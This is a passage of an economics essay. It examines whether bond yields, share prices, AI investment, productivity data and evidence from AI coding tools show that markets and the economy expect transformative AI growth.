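The interest-rate equation implies that high rates could reflect either expectations of rapid growth or fear of extinction. The link between growth and interest rates is disputed. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that countries with higher expected and actual growth tend to have higher medium-term real rates. Several earlier studies, many using short-term rates, found a weak or negative relationship.

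*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; July 2026 version) examines how US government bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

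Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where people forecast when general AI will arrive, to separate good AI news from bad. The fall in yields was large and statistically significant only around releases after which the expected date moved closer. The pattern held when they dropped any one, two or three releases, so a few unusual dates don't explain it.

In the simplest model, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth or see a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. With γ at 2, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Neither change is an obvious response to a better AI model. Thirty such effects would also have lowered yields by almost three percentage points in total. Yields didn't fall that much, so either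 other news pushed them back up or the effects wore off.

Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question with "No" when an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper appeared. Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors may take transformative AI seriously, because AI releases wouldn't otherwise move government bond prices. Both readings are possible because yields do respond to AI news, but in the opposite direction to what expectations of a growth explosion would produce.

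Other explanations allow yields to fall while expected growth rises:

- **Unequal gains.** AI may benefit people who own shares and hurt the households that buy safe bonds. Those households would then save more.
- **Rich savers.** If the gains go mostly to wealthy people, who save a large part of their income, demand for safe assets rises.
- **Safer government debt.** Faster growth would bring in more tax revenue, so investors might accept a lower yield on Treasury bonds. *The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI**, a post written with two economists who developed this explanation, disputes that falling yields are bad news for growth.

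A follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), offers some support for explanations based on who gains from AI. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, yields fall when companies release models they keep under their own control, but rise when they release models that anyone can download. Freely available models might spread the gains more widely, so that ordinary savers also expect to be richer. Other differences between the two kinds of release could also explain the results.

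### Why a small chance of an explosion barely shows

Suppose there is a probability q that growth explodes early in the life of a 30-year bond. If people's consumption grows by 15 percent a year for 20 years, they end up 16 times as rich, and with γ at 2 an extra dollar is worth less than 1 percent as much to them as before. The bond is then nearly worthless to its owner, as it would be after extinction. Its price today is therefore lower by a factor of about 1 − q, and its annual yield is higher by

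−ln(1 − q) / 30.

| Chance of an explosion or extinction | Increase in the 30-year yield |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 points |
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 25% | 0.96 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |

Investors could therefore put the chance of a growth explosion at 10% without clearly affecting bond yields. If they put it at 50%, the effect would be obvious. Low yields are evidence that investors don't expect an explosion, but not that they dismiss the possibility.

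A rise in bond yields in late 2026 would be weak evidence of faster growth to come, because oil was expensive and investors expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise interest rates, both of which can also push yields up.

### What share prices and investment imply

High share prices might seem to be better evidence, but they are even harder to interpret. A standard formula values a share at

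price = dividend / (required return − dividend growth).

A share that pays a $1 dividend is worth $25 if investors require a return of 7 percent and dividends grow by 3 percent a year. If AI raises growth throughout the economy by one percentage point, dividends grow by 4 percent, but with γ at 2 the required return rises to 9 percent and the price falls to $20. Faster growth can therefore make shares cheaper. High prices for AI shares mainly show that investors expect AI companies to earn large profits, which could come from taking business from other companies.

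The prices also do not reflect a settled judgement. South Korea's main share index closed 5.5 percent lower one day in October 2026 as investors sold AI-related shares, according to Republic World's *IMF Raises Its Forecast for World Growth This Year* (2026).

AI companies' spending may reveal more about expected growth than their share prices do. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 paper by Wachter and Wachter, who argue that the huge investments of large US technology firms, together with industry forecasts, imply expectations of high GDP growth. Those expectations are very uncertain, and competition could also explain some of the spending. A company might build data centres because it fears losing customers to a rival, even if it expects the industry as a whole to earn too little on such investments.

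### Spending on AI and gains from using it

Economic growth in the United States is still ordinary. GDP grew an average of 2.4 percent a year in the five years to 2025. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast growth of 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). In December Wall Street economists expected 2.6 percent for 2026 and 1.9 to 2.5 percent for 2027, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026).

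AI's most visible contribution to growth so far is the money companies spend on it. Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) estimates that AI investment added 0.4 percentage points to US growth in 2025. This differs from the gains in most growth models, because a data centre counts towards GDP when a company builds it, whether or not anyone becomes more productive by using it.

The effect on growth also depends on how fast the spending rises. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *Economists boost US growth forecasts for third quarter* (2026) thought AI-related capital spending might exceed $1 trillion in 2026 and $1.5 trillion in 2027. If it then stayed at $1.5 trillion, it would add nothing further to growth. This is why forecasters expect the US economy to slow a little as AI investment matures.

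Imports also reduce the effect. If an American company buys $10 billion of foreign chips, investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports, so GDP doesn't change. The IMF expects the large share of imports in AI investment to offset its boost to US growth. Countries that make the equipment, such as South Korea and Malaysia, gain more directly.

Gains from *using* AI should appear in productivity instead. In the five years to 2025, US labour productivity grew by 1.9 percent a year and TFP by about 1 percent, and neither rate is unusual. More encouragingly, Kiplinger's *What is AI Worth to the Economy?* reports that inflation-adjusted revenue per worker at S&P 500 companies has risen since late 2022, after 15 flat years. But few of those companies can have used much AI in 2023, and revenue per worker can rise for other reasons, such as higher profit margins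 or more outsourcing.

We can't conclude much yet from the lack of a productivity boom. Anthropic's usage data implied a TFP gain of only about 0.3 percent by mid-2026. Spread over three or four years, that is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, too little to stand out from the usual ups and downs. The Census survey from late 2025 found that 18 percent of firms use AI, but that is no more conclusive, because most of them may use it for only a few tasks.

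### Much more code, slightly more software

Programmers were among the first workers to use AI heavily, so their output is an early sign of how gains on single tasks affect a whole business. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who started using AI tools with similar developers who didn't.

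Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40 percent, measured by the number of commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program. Adding AI agents that work interactively with the programmer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent. The gains were smaller at stages closer to a finished product. MIT Sloan reports that developers worked on 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases.

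Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for tasks in the whole economy. At an elasticity of 0.25, the two-task formula implies that coding accounts for about 57 percent of the cost of a release if coding activity rises to 2.8 times its old level and releases rise to 1.3 times theirs. Unlimited free code would then raise releases by only 33 percent, so the 30 percent increase would already be most of the gain available from faster coding alone.

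This is some of the most direct evidence for weak links, but it covers a short period in one industry. Programmers who spend less time coding can learn to do more design and testing, and AI may take over those steps too. Commits are also an imperfect measure of coding, because AI might lead programmers to save their work in smaller pieces. If so, coding rose by less than 180 percent, and the bottleneck is less severe than it looks.

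Demand may be another limit. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. People have limited time for apps, so some of the additional software may be worth little. The result is weaker evidence about software that companies write for themselves, which never appears in an app store.

### Which scenarios the data already count against

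Ordinary growth in 2026 is consistent with almost every scenario, including an explosion in the 2030s. The exception is the simulation in which all machines have improved as fast as computers since 2020. GATE's date of 2035 for 30 percent growth still looks too early, because even the roughly $1 trillion that analysts expected companies to spend on AI in 2026 is a small fraction of what the model's planner would invest.

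Anthropic's extreme scenario is still possible. But if growth in 2027 stays within the 1.9 to 2.5 percent that Wall Street expects, the economy would have to start growing at double-digit rates almost immediately afterward to reach the scenario's size by 2030.

Some evidence also suggests that the lowest forecasts are too low. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. If every developer published 30 percent more releases at no extra cost, and each release was worth as much as before, GDP would rise by about 0.6 percent. Acemoglu expected 0.71 percent from the whole economy over ten years. The app data suggest that the additional releases are worth less than the old ones, and not every developer uses these tools. But if software adds even half of the 0.6 percent, Acemoglu's total leaves little room for gains in other industries.
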